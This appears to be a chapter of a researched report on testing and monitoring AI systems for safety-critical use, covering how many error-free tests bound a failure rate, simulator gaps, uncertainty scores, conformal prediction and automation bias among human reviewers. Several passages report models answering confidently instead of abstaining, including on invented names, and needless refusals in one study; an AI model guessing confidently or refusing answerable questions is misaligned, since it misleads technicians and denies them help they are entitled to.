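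Some errors appear only when testers repeat a question. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different answers about Kalai's birthday. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 20, a single test of that question has a 95% chance of missing it. Testing it 20 times lowers that chance to 36%. Testers still need a wide range of questions, because some errors depend on which equipment the question is about.

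### How many error-free tests are enough

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases. The probability that it passes one randomly chosen test is 1 − p, and the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, testers set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

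n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests, so n error-free tests bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, if a system answers 500 questions about isolation steps without error, its failure rate could still be 0.6%.

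Published tests are often much smaller. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) gave five language models 50 spoken-style commands each for controlling a machine, and the best, GPT-5 mini, carried out 49 correctly. With one failure in 50, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. Even with no failures, it could have been as high as about 6%.

The plant's managers tolerate one dangerous false answer in 100,000. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 300,000 test questions, as many as the technicians ask in 30 years. If one dangerous answer turns up, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

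A system that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. A system whose true rate of dangerous answers is half the limit would give an average of 1.5 in 300,000, so its chance of passing with none is only 22%. At a tenth of the limit, the chance of passing rises to 74%. Developers therefore need a system with a rate well below the limit before they pay for a test of this size.

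The rule also requires the tests to be independent and representative of real use. Rewording 500 questions into 300,000 would satisfy neither condition. In the orthodontic audit, responses to the same item were very similar where they had clinical consequences, so repeating an item added less information than a new one would have.

Formal verification, which tries to prove that a program meets a requirement for every permitted input, could in principle replace some of this testing. But the National Academies say that existing methods cannot provide meaningful safety guarantees for large general-purpose models, and that methods for verifying perception networks lag far behind the networks in use. Formal verification is more realistic for small, fixed components such as the register check.

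### Concentrating on the dangerous cases

The plant can run fewer than 300,000 tests by leaving out questions that cannot lead to harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 questions a year concern the four hazards on the managers' list, and the rest concern harmless matters such as paint codes. The limit of 0.1 dangerous answers a year then becomes one per 20,000 questions about those hazards, which requires 60,000 error-free tests.

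Suppose the engineers also discover that dangerous answers arise only in special circumstances, such as when two valves have similar numbers or a datasheet has recently changed. If 100 questions a year fit this description, the limit for them is one in 1,000, and 3,000 tests are enough. In general,

tests needed ≈ 3 × share of questions that can be dangerous / tolerated rate per question

The saving is justified only if the remaining questions are safe. If the other 9,900 questions a year produce one dangerous answer per 99,000, they reach the limit on their own, and none of the 3,000 tests would reveal the problem. The engineers should also test a random sample of ordinary questions, although a small sample can only rule out a large mistake in their reasoning.

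Questions with false premises deserve extra testing. In the orthodontic audit, nearly all the consequential errors came from items that mentioned something that had been made up, although the audit's rules for classifying errors partly explain this. A technician who misreads a label may ask about a valve that doesn't exist, and the assistant should not supply a pressure for it.

To estimate the overall error rate, testers can also use importance sampling, a common form of rare-event sampling. They test rare dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then weight the results to correct for this. If questions about similar valve numbers make up 1% of real use but half the tests, each error on them counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of an error. The correction requires reliable figures for how often such cases occur in real use. If the true figure for these questions is 3%, their estimated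 contribution to the overall error rate will be a third of what it should be.

Fault injection reduces the work further because testers don't have to wait for the model to make a mistake. The register check must catch at least 98% of the wrong pressure limits that reach it. The engineers can insert 150 wrong limits instead of waiting 150 years for the model to produce them at one a year. If the check blocks all 150, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2% on its miss rate.

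This shortcut assumes that inserted errors resemble real ones. The two differed in the label audits, where software found most of the boxes researchers had removed but far fewer of the annotators' own errors. If the engineers insert only neat values such as "16 bar", they learn nothing about answers such as "sixteen bar" or a value in the wrong unit. They should start from errors the assistant has made and check each form of error separately.

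### How far the simulator differs from reality

The bound applies only to situations like those the simulator produces, no matter how many tests the system passes. Suppose the assistant answers 300,000 simulated questions safely, but 1% of real questions are of a kind the simulator never generates. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one in 100 of those, its real rate of dangerous answers is at least one in 10,000, ten times the plant's limit.

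*The Average Patient* (2026) measured part of this gap by comparing psychiatric patients played by 17 language models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas real people differed much more in which symptoms they had. Larger models, reasoning and more detailed instructions reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

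Such patients include too few of the unusual people who are most likely to expose a rare error. Simulated users also tend to cooperate too readily, so Mittal and colleagues had to specify behaviour such as resisting and playing down symptoms. They asked local experts to compare the simulated users' style with samples of earlier conversations. A plant could do the same with its technicians' questions, keeping the abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing valve numbers.

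A simulator may rank two systems correctly even when its estimates of their failure rates are wrong. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared a model trained with simulated patients against the same model without that training. In a randomised, double-blind trial where psychiatrists played the patients, the model with this training did better. An automated evaluation with 127 simulated scenarios found the same advantage. But on the 60 scenarios from the trial, the simulated evaluation differed from the human one in some places. Psychiatrists playing patients are also a kind of simulation, so this comparison doesn't measure the whole gap between the automated evaluation and clinical practice.

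Vyas and Mercangöz's check that simulated the next 30 minutes used an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current state. An operator of a real plant would have to estimate that state from imperfect instruments and predict the next 30 minutes with an imperfect model. The shutdown figures for that check are therefore probably better than a real plant would achieve.

Some developers avoid part of the gap by using physical test equipment. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected GPT-4o to live measurements from a rig that imitates part of a small nuclear reactor. The model guided a start-up in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses. This shows that the connection works, but one start-up scenario gives almost no information about how often the model's advice would be wrong.

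Developers can measure the gap for their own system by running the same scenarios in the simulator and under supervised real conditions, then comparing the failure rates. If the assistant fails on 2% of simulated questions about recently revised datasheets and 6% of real ones, the simulator understates the failure rate for that scenario by a factor of three. The developers would need several hundred real questions to establish the difference with any confidence, and they should not apply the same factor to other scenarios.

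### What simulated and real trials cost

Simulated trials can be very cheap once the simulator exists. Vyas and Mercangöz paid $1.58 in model fees for the 100 runs in which GPT-5 nano decided only at new events. Those runs included 32 shutdowns, which would have cost $640,000 in a real plant at the $20,000 per shutdown that they assume for their imaginary one. The $1.58 excludes the computers and the labour of building the simulator. That labour could be the largest expense when the simulator models an existing plant in detail.

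Nascimento and colleagues ran all their crossings on one ordinary laptop. Assuming each took 40 seconds, the whole experiment needed about 204 hours of computing. Assuming a test track could run 100 crossings a day, at $5,000 a day, the same experiment would take 184 days and cost about $920,000, plus the damage from nearly 500 collisions. Real trials make more sense for the few scenarios found to be dangerous in simulation, with soft dummy vehicles in place of cars.

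For the maintenance assistant, judging the answers costs far more than producing them. If an engineer at $80 an hour needs three minutes per answer, checking 300,000 answers takes 15,000 hours and costs $1.2 million. Checking the 3,000 concentrated tests takes 150 hours and costs $12,000, though the plant may have to repeat some of them whenever the supplier updates the model. Software can reduce the cost by comparing pressure limits with the register, so that engineers judge only isolation steps and other answers that have no single value to compare.

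## Measuring uncertainty while the system runs

Tests before release estimate how often a system gives false answers but don't show which answers will be false. To look for those, developers use uncertainty scores, which the system computes for each output as it runs. If a score is too high, the system can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or pass the question to a person.

Uncertainty scores are most useful where there is nothing to check an answer against. For example, the chemical plant's equipment register lists set pressures, but not whether a seal material suits an unusual mixture. However, a score reflects the model's behaviour, such as how much its answers vary, and a model can behave the same way whether it is right or wrong.

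The choice of uncertainty score depends on what the model's supplier reveals. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis) reviewed 50 studies published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen of the methods needed word probabilities or the model's internal activity, while 34 needed only its text. Text-only methods are probably more common because companies offer the most capable models through interfaces that reveal only text.

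### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a score based on these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. This makes long answers seem less certain. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of five tokens scores 77% and an answer of 20 tokens scores 36%. Developers usually correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.

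The average can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose the maintenance assistant writes "The set pressure of RV-117 is 16 bar" in 12 tokens, with a probability of 99% for 11 of them and 55% for "16". The corrected score is 94%, although the model gave other pressures a combined probability of 45%. A developer who knows which part of the answer is dangerous can score that part by itself. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with handwritten cheques, where one misread digit changes the amount but little else in the answer. The gap in probability between the two most likely candidates for that digit can still reveal the doubt. Some suppliers don't provide enough data to compute this gap. In these tests, GPT-5.4 returned a probability for only one candidate per token.

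Developers can also ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words, but the stated confidence comes from the same process as the answer. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on the model's own words were the best at spotting answers that express doubt and the worst at spotting confabulations, which are confident errors that persist however the question is worded. In a related method, P(True), developers show the model its answer beside some alternatives, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "True" as the score.

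### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model has no basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time. Developers can therefore ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how much the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the best-known version of this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

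Comparing the wording would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues instead sample ten answers and use a language model to group them. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. They then compute the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here, p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings found. In the simplest version, p(c) is just the share of the answers with that meaning. Suppose the maintenance assistant answers a question about a seal ten times and names one material seven times, another twice and a third once. Then

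SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Researchers usually judge such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, AUROC averaged 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now several generations old.

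Mistakes in grouping answers distort the uncertainty score. Farquhar and colleagues' method raised a false alarm because it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings. Grouping answers that differ in meaning is more dangerous, since it can hide uncertainty. Pawar and colleagues group answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and the embeddings of "10 bar" and "16 bar" may be similar enough for the two to count as one meaning. When the answer is a number, ordinary code should compare the values and units.

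The main drawback is that the model has to answer each question ten times. At the August 2025 prices used earlier, reading the retrieved passages for a year's 10,000 questions would cost $30 to $1,900 instead of $3 to $190, unless the supplier charges for the input only once. Grouping ten answers takes another 18 to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another. If the model generates the answers in parallel, the technician waits for the slowest one and then for the grouping.

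### Ten identical wrong answers

If all ten answers have the same meaning, that meaning has a probability of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is zero, whether the answers are right or wrong.

This check would miss the error about RV-117 because the search returned a passage from the datasheet for RV-171. All ten prompts therefore contain "Set pressure: 16 bar", and the model repeats 16 bar ten times. As Huang points out, agreement among samples from one model is not independent confirmation. Repeating the search by a different method, or asking a model that has its own copy of the records, would at least allow the answers to differ.

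When a model hallucinates, its sampled answers often all have the same meaning. Pawar and colleagues sampled ten answers to most questions and grouped them by meaning. Among the questions where the model hallucinated, the share with only one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts, in which many names and figures resembled one another. Word probabilities can help detect these single-meaning hallucinations, but not reliably. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of them looked more certain by this measure than a typical correct answer.

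More randomness in the sampling doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.5 to 1.2. The average AUROC of one family of methods rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on questions that require combining facts from several documents, but fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on the ambiguous questions.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is not meant for consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. They use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Kim and colleagues use the word for an error that no rewording corrects, and that may well be the same wrong answer every time. A claim that a product "detects confabulations" therefore means little until the vendor defines the term.

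### Probes of internal activity

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong. To build one, developers run the model on questions with known answers, save the hidden states, label each answer as right or wrong, and fit a formula such as

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

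where h is the hidden state and the training chooses the weights w and the constant b. At run time, the probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no delay.

The developers have to label examples in advance, and they need access to the model's hidden states, which companies that rent out models rarely give. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids the need for that access by passing the finished text through a separate open model and probing that one. The plant could do this with a rented assistant, although it would have to run the second model itself.

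Probes can do very well on familiar material. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on questions from the benchmark HaluEval. The HaluEval result is suspect because ChatGPT wrote that benchmark's false answers on request, and a probe may learn to recognise how such answers are written.

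In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe direction derived from ready-made pairs of true and false examples scored 0.943 on such pairs but only 0.477, no better than chance, on text the model had generated itself. A buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor tested a probe on the model's own errors.

### Scores for perception systems

A perception system usually has no time to process the same image repeatedly, and doing so would normally give the same result. Developers can instead train several detectors, each from a different random starting point, and run them side by side. If one of five detectors reports a car and the other four report an empty road, the car may not be there. Running five detectors takes about five times the computing power of running one. The detectors may also share mistakes, because they usually learn from the same images and labels. If the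 annotators overlooked people in wheelchairs, all five may overlook them too.

Different types of sensors are less likely to share a weakness. A camera may mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist, but a laser scanner will measure a flat surface. An insect on a rear camera's lens, like the one in Nascimento and colleagues' example, would look like a giant object in the image but produce no matching radar echo. But disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Radar can miss a pedestrian that the camera detects, so software that deletes every object without a radar echo would miss some real pedestrians. Heavy rain can also degrade several sensors at once.

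A third kind of score measures how far an input lies from the training data. The detector summarises an image as a list of numbers z, and software compares this with the average μ of the training images:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the training images vary and which features vary together. With only one feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average brightness of the training images is 50 with a standard deviation of 5, an image with a brightness of 70 has a distance of 4. The calculation takes little compute and can reveal when a car has driven into conditions its developers didn't prepare for. However, the distance doesn't show whether a detection is correct. A detector may correctly identify a truck in an unusual colour, and it may report a phantom object on a road that looks just like thousands of its training images.

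### Calibration, detection and false alarms

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual share of correct outputs. If the maintenance assistant marks 1,000 answers as 95% certain, about 950 of them should be right. Developers can often repair poor calibration by replacing each score with the share of correct answers they observed at that score on a separate set of questions. Checking high confidence scores takes many questions. By the 3/n rule, the plant would need about 3,000 answers marked "99.9% certain", all of them correct, to support that label with 95% confidence.

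How useful a score is for finding false answers depends on how well it separates them from right ones. Even a perfectly calibrated score may not separate them at all. The assistant gives false answers to 2% of questions, so a program that marked every answer "98% certain" would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the false ones.

The detection rate is the share of false answers that a score flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises both rates. The table applies three thresholds of a hypothetical score to the assistant's 10,000 answers a year, of which 200 are false and 9,800 correct.

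| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 30% | 180 | 2,940 | 6% |
| Medium | 70% | 10% | 140 | 980 | 13% |
| High | 40% | 2% | 80 | 196 | 29% |

Most flags are false alarms at every threshold, because correct answers outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. The score's AUROC is about 0.87, higher than many published results for repeated sampling. But if it detects dangerous and harmless errors equally well, even the low threshold lets through one of the ten dangerous answers each year, ten times the 0.1 a year that the managers tolerate for all hazards together. The choice of threshold also depends on what a flag costs and who will deal with it.

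### Recent comparisons

Pawar and colleagues compared 13 methods on seven datasets with four models. The table gives the AUROC of five methods on GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models. "Graded similarity" is a version of semantic entropy that measures how alike the answers are instead of sorting them into groups. "Token variation" measures how much the average word probability changes from one sampled answer to the next. The hybrid multiplies how improbable one answer is by how much its meaning differs from the others. The trained combination learns from labelled examples how to weigh both kinds of evidence.

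| Method | Finance and law questions | Financial summaries | Questions combining several facts | Questions about a passage | Handwritten cheques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Graded similarity | 0.538 | 0.750 | 0.668 | 0.549 | 0.774 |
| Token variation | 0.721 | 0.560 | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.812 |
| Hybrid | 0.580 | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.621 | 0.770 |
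| Trained combination | 0.714 | 0.630 | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.808 |

Standard semantic entropy was nearly useless on four of these five datasets, presumably because GPT-5.4 repeated its errors so consistently. No method was best in all 26 usable pairings of model and dataset, but trained combinations led or tied in 11 and came within 0.05 of the best method in 20. Most datasets had 200 questions or fewer, and on every one the best method's margin of error overlapped with another method's. The financial summaries, with their confusable names and nearby figures, most closely resemble a plant's records. Results on them depended heavily on the model, and graded similarity scored 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini but 0.750 with GPT-5.4.

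Simple methods can perform about as well as more complex ones. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four methods on two small models that can run on a phone or laptop, using 200 trivia questions for each model. With Llama 3.2, a basic word-overlap score reached 0.836, compared with 0.691 for semantic entropy. With Qwen2.5, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.892 to 0.873. The margins of error overlapped for both models, so a team should try word overlap, which takes less computation, before semantic entropy.

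In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an uncertainty threshold achieves the error rate that developers intend. Using one set of questions, they chose the most permissive threshold that kept the error rate among answered questions within a target, then measured the error rate on another set. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions and the target was strict, thresholds based on entropy left the error rate well above the target. A cluster of wrong answers had almost no entropy, so no threshold could separate them from the correct answers.

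Combining semantic entropy with a probe generally came closer to the target error rate than using entropy alone, with the clearest exception on the hardest medical questions. On trivia questions, semantic entropy outperformed the probe for two of the four models and did worse for one, and the two scores were only moderately correlated. The models were small, and the strictest target tested was an error rate of 5%, thousands of times higher than the plant's limit for isolation steps.

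For larger models, the best evidence concerns a very simple check. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 difficult factual questions twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply the following rates:

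| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one-third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed between 8% and 27% of the correct answers. For most uses, these results justify making three calls per question instead of one. But the check leaves at least a third of the errors, all of which the model made twice.

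### Scores on unfamiliar questions

A technician most needs a warning when a question differs from anything the developers tried, but trained detectors tend to perform worse on those questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on the activity of individual neurons in one subject area and tested them in others. *TriLens* (2026) did the same for three probes across four question sets. The table gives the AUROCs.

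| Detector | What changed | Familiar material | Unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | Subject area | 0.783 | 0.563 |
| SAPLMA probe | Question set | 0.778 | 0.678 |
| ICR probe | Question set | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| TriLens probe | Question set | 0.907 | 0.848 |

The TriLens probe, which measures how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is at each layer, avoided a large drop in performance. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two question sets, but they did not transfer robustly to a third, probably because the sets differed in answer format and kinds of error.

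Detectors also transfer better to some tasks than to others. *Grounding Probes* trained its detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another. They scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries. A plant can't assume that a probe tested on summarisation will work on summaries of its own inspection reports.

Detectors transfer less well to a new model than to new questions. *CHORD* (2026) moved three established kinds of detector between three models of about the same size, and the detectors' accuracy fell almost to chance. After any update to the model, developers should assume an old probe no longer works until they have retested it. Semantic entropy has the advantage of needing no training examples, but its results on GPT-5.4 show that it can also fail on a new model.

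### Why models answer instead of abstaining

It would be simpler if the model itself declined whenever it lacked the information, but models vary widely in how often they do. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5 nano assigned properties to 0.5% of the invented names, Llama 3.2 3B to 92%, and the models as a group to about a third.

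Benchmarks that reward guessing explain part of the problem. The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues made all four models safer but lowered their accuracy. The team then added the scoring rule to each question, such as how much credit the model would get for abstaining. Under these rules, every model scored higher with the check than without it. This held even when abstaining earned nothing, because the system then used the second answer to choose a better one.

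The models abstained more when the stated penalty for an error rose, but not enough. With a nine-point penalty, all four models scored below zero without the check, so fewer than 90% of the answers they gave were correct. Telling an assistant to answer only if it is 90% sure therefore does not ensure that 90% of its answers are correct. The models also scored below zero with a three-point penalty, where breaking even requires 75% of answers to be correct.

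Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause inside the model. They gave ten open models questions that were impossible to answer, for instance because a necessary document was missing. Just before writing its first token, a model has a score for every possible token. The researchers subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin a reply such as "I don't know" from the highest score among tokens that would begin a normal answer. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering.

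This difference was usually lower for impossible questions, so the models carried some information about whether an answer existed. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of impossible questions, ranging from 11% to 41% between models. Nguyen and colleagues switched parts of each model on and off, and traced the decision to answer or abstain to typically about 5% of its components. Components that push towards answering tend to act in the earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

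Strengthening the late components cut unwarranted answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier trained on the activity of all these components did better. It reduced needless refusals to 12.7% and was right about whether to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning. On two unfamiliar datasets, this gain averaged 6.9 points. Semantic entropy was close to chance at this task, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60.

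The study covers only impossible questions. If the prompt includes the datasheet for RV-171, the question looks answerable, and the model may show no internal sign of a problem that could be amplified.

Inviting a model to express doubt is easy and often works, but uncertainty scores are less likely to catch the confabulations that remain. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 36% of the questions that two models got wrong were confabulations when the instructions asked only for an answer. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", the models expressed doubt at least once on most of these questions, and the share of confabulations fell to 4%. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 34.2% before, though the detectors differed widely.

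### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses scores to produce a group of candidate answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. It needs a held-out set, meaning examples with known answers that nobody used to train or tune the model. For example, the scores could be the probabilities that the maintenance assistant assigns to the plant's approved isolation procedures when choosing among them.

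1. The engineers collect 199 held-out questions and mark the correct procedure for each.
2. For each question, software subtracts the probability of the correct procedure from 1. A high result means that the model favoured something else.
3. The engineers choose an error rate, here 10%. They sort the 199 results from lowest to highest and take the 180th, because 180 is 90% of 200. Suppose it is 0.85.
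4. For each new question, software keeps every procedure with a result of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

For n held-out questions and an error rate α, the engineers take the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 199, its result is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 places in the sorted order. The chance that it is among the lowest 180 is 180/200, or 90%, and in that case step 4 keeps the correct procedure. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated or even sensible, though a poor model produces larger groups.

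Suppose a technician asks a question and the assistant assigns a probability of 55% to the procedure for pump P-12, 30% to the one for P-21 and less than 15% to each of the others. The group then contains the P-12 and P-21 procedures, and the assistant should ask which pump the technician means.

The method needs a lot of data to meet strict limits. Position (n + 1)(1 − α) must not exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. The managers' limit for isolation steps alone is 0.01 dangerous answers a year, or one in 100,000 if technicians ask 1,000 such questions a year. The engineers would need 99,999 held-out questions, which would take about a century to collect at that rate. With fewer, the rule would be safe but useless, because it would have to keep every procedure.

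### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applied this method to robots and introduced a planner called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A language model writes several possible actions and labels them with letters, along with an option for "none of these". The probability the model gives each letter is that option's score, and a held-out set of similar tasks determines the cut-off.

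If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If both bowls remain, it asks the person to choose. For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the whole sequence by its least certain step. They report that KnowNo met its target success rate with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly.

The guarantee also covers all tasks together, including those where the robot asks. Suppose the target is 90% and the robot acts alone in half the tasks. If all the errors fall in that half, one in five of its unassisted actions can be wrong while the guarantee still holds. The guarantee can also hold when the method does badly on rare questions. If 95% of the plant's questions concern common pumps and the correct procedure is in the group for 93% of them, the overall rate reaches 90% even if the method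 succeeds for only a third of the questions about rare pumps. Engineers can calibrate each type of equipment separately, but they then need held-out questions for each type.

The guarantee weakens when new questions stop resembling the held-out ones. A new pump, a revised procedure or an update to the model can cause this. If 5% of questions concern equipment missing from the held-out set, the method might fail on all of them, so the guaranteed rate falls from 90% to 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. The 5% is an estimate, so the plant can't be sure of the 85.5% either. In 2024, Ulmer and colleagues proposed giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble the current input. This helps with gradual change but can't supply examples of a pump that nobody has asked about.

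Later methods extend the idea to free text. In conformal abstention, software samples several responses, measures how similar they are, and uses held-out questions to set when the system should decline to answer. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality in 2024. It splits an answer into separate claims and deletes the least certain ones until the rest meet a target. They report that answers were fully correct 80% to 90% of the time and kept most of their content. Huang notes that the control in conformal abstention depends on the calibration setting, and that the guarantee in conformal factuality doesn't ensure an informative answer. If conformal factuality deleted an uncertain but necessary step from an isolation procedure, the result would still count as a success, because the guarantee covers only the claims that remain.

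## Having people check the output

The KnowNo robot asks a person whenever it can't choose between two bowls, and its guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. But people make mistakes, particularly when a machine has already suggested an answer. Automation bias, people's readiness to accept automated advice, affects trained experts as well as beginners. Its size varies greatly between tasks, though, and some combinations of people and software catch more than people working alone.

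### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an engineer at the chemical plant has to approve the maintenance assistant's answers before technicians see them. If an answer contains the false set pressure for RV-117, the engineer can catch the error only with independent evidence, such as the equipment register, because the cited passage does give 16 bar. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 also had to consult the original intelligence.

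Reviewers need enough expertise to interpret the evidence. Anyone who can read can compare a set pressure with the register, but only an engineer who knows the pump will notice that an isolation procedure leaves out a drain valve. That engineer also needs enough time. If each procedure takes five minutes to check and technicians ask for 1,000 a year, checking them takes about 83 hours a year. If a manager allows only one minute per procedure, the engineer will sign all of them but properly check few.

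Reviewers must also have the authority to refuse, and refusing should be no harder than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. A plant that lets engineers approve with one click but makes them fill in a form to refuse creates the same problem. Some systems act after a fixed time unless a person vetoes the action, so a reviewer who is busy elsewhere in effect approves it.

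Finally, reviewers need few enough alarms to take each one seriously. With the medium threshold in the earlier example, the assistant's uncertainty score flags 1,120 answers a year, and only one flag in eight is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that frequent false alarms often lead people to ignore an aid altogether, which researchers call disuse.

An experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant gives some support for reducing alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups with different kinds of support. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Participants whose screens filtered out minor alarms were less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than participants who saw every alarm. Filtering made no significant difference to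 errors in two easier scenarios without a flood of alarms. The researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance, and the result needs repeating.

### Following bad advice and missing what the system didn't flag

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a technician sets RV-117 to 16 bar. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out. An engineer who checks the seven steps in an isolation procedure may find them all correct and not notice that an eighth is missing.

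Uncertainty flags can cause errors of omission too. At the medium threshold, 60 of the assistant's 200 false answers each year have no flag. A technician who has learned to check flagged answers may conclude that unflagged ones need no checking.

Most experiments test only whether people follow wrong advice, so there is less evidence on omissions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements, in which their accuracy fell when the AI missed a cancer. A reviewer can guard against omissions by starting from something other than the AI's answer. For example, an engineer checking an isolation procedure for a pump could mark every line into the pump on the piping diagram before reading the assistant's steps.

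### Trials in which experts received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, NEJM AI). The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

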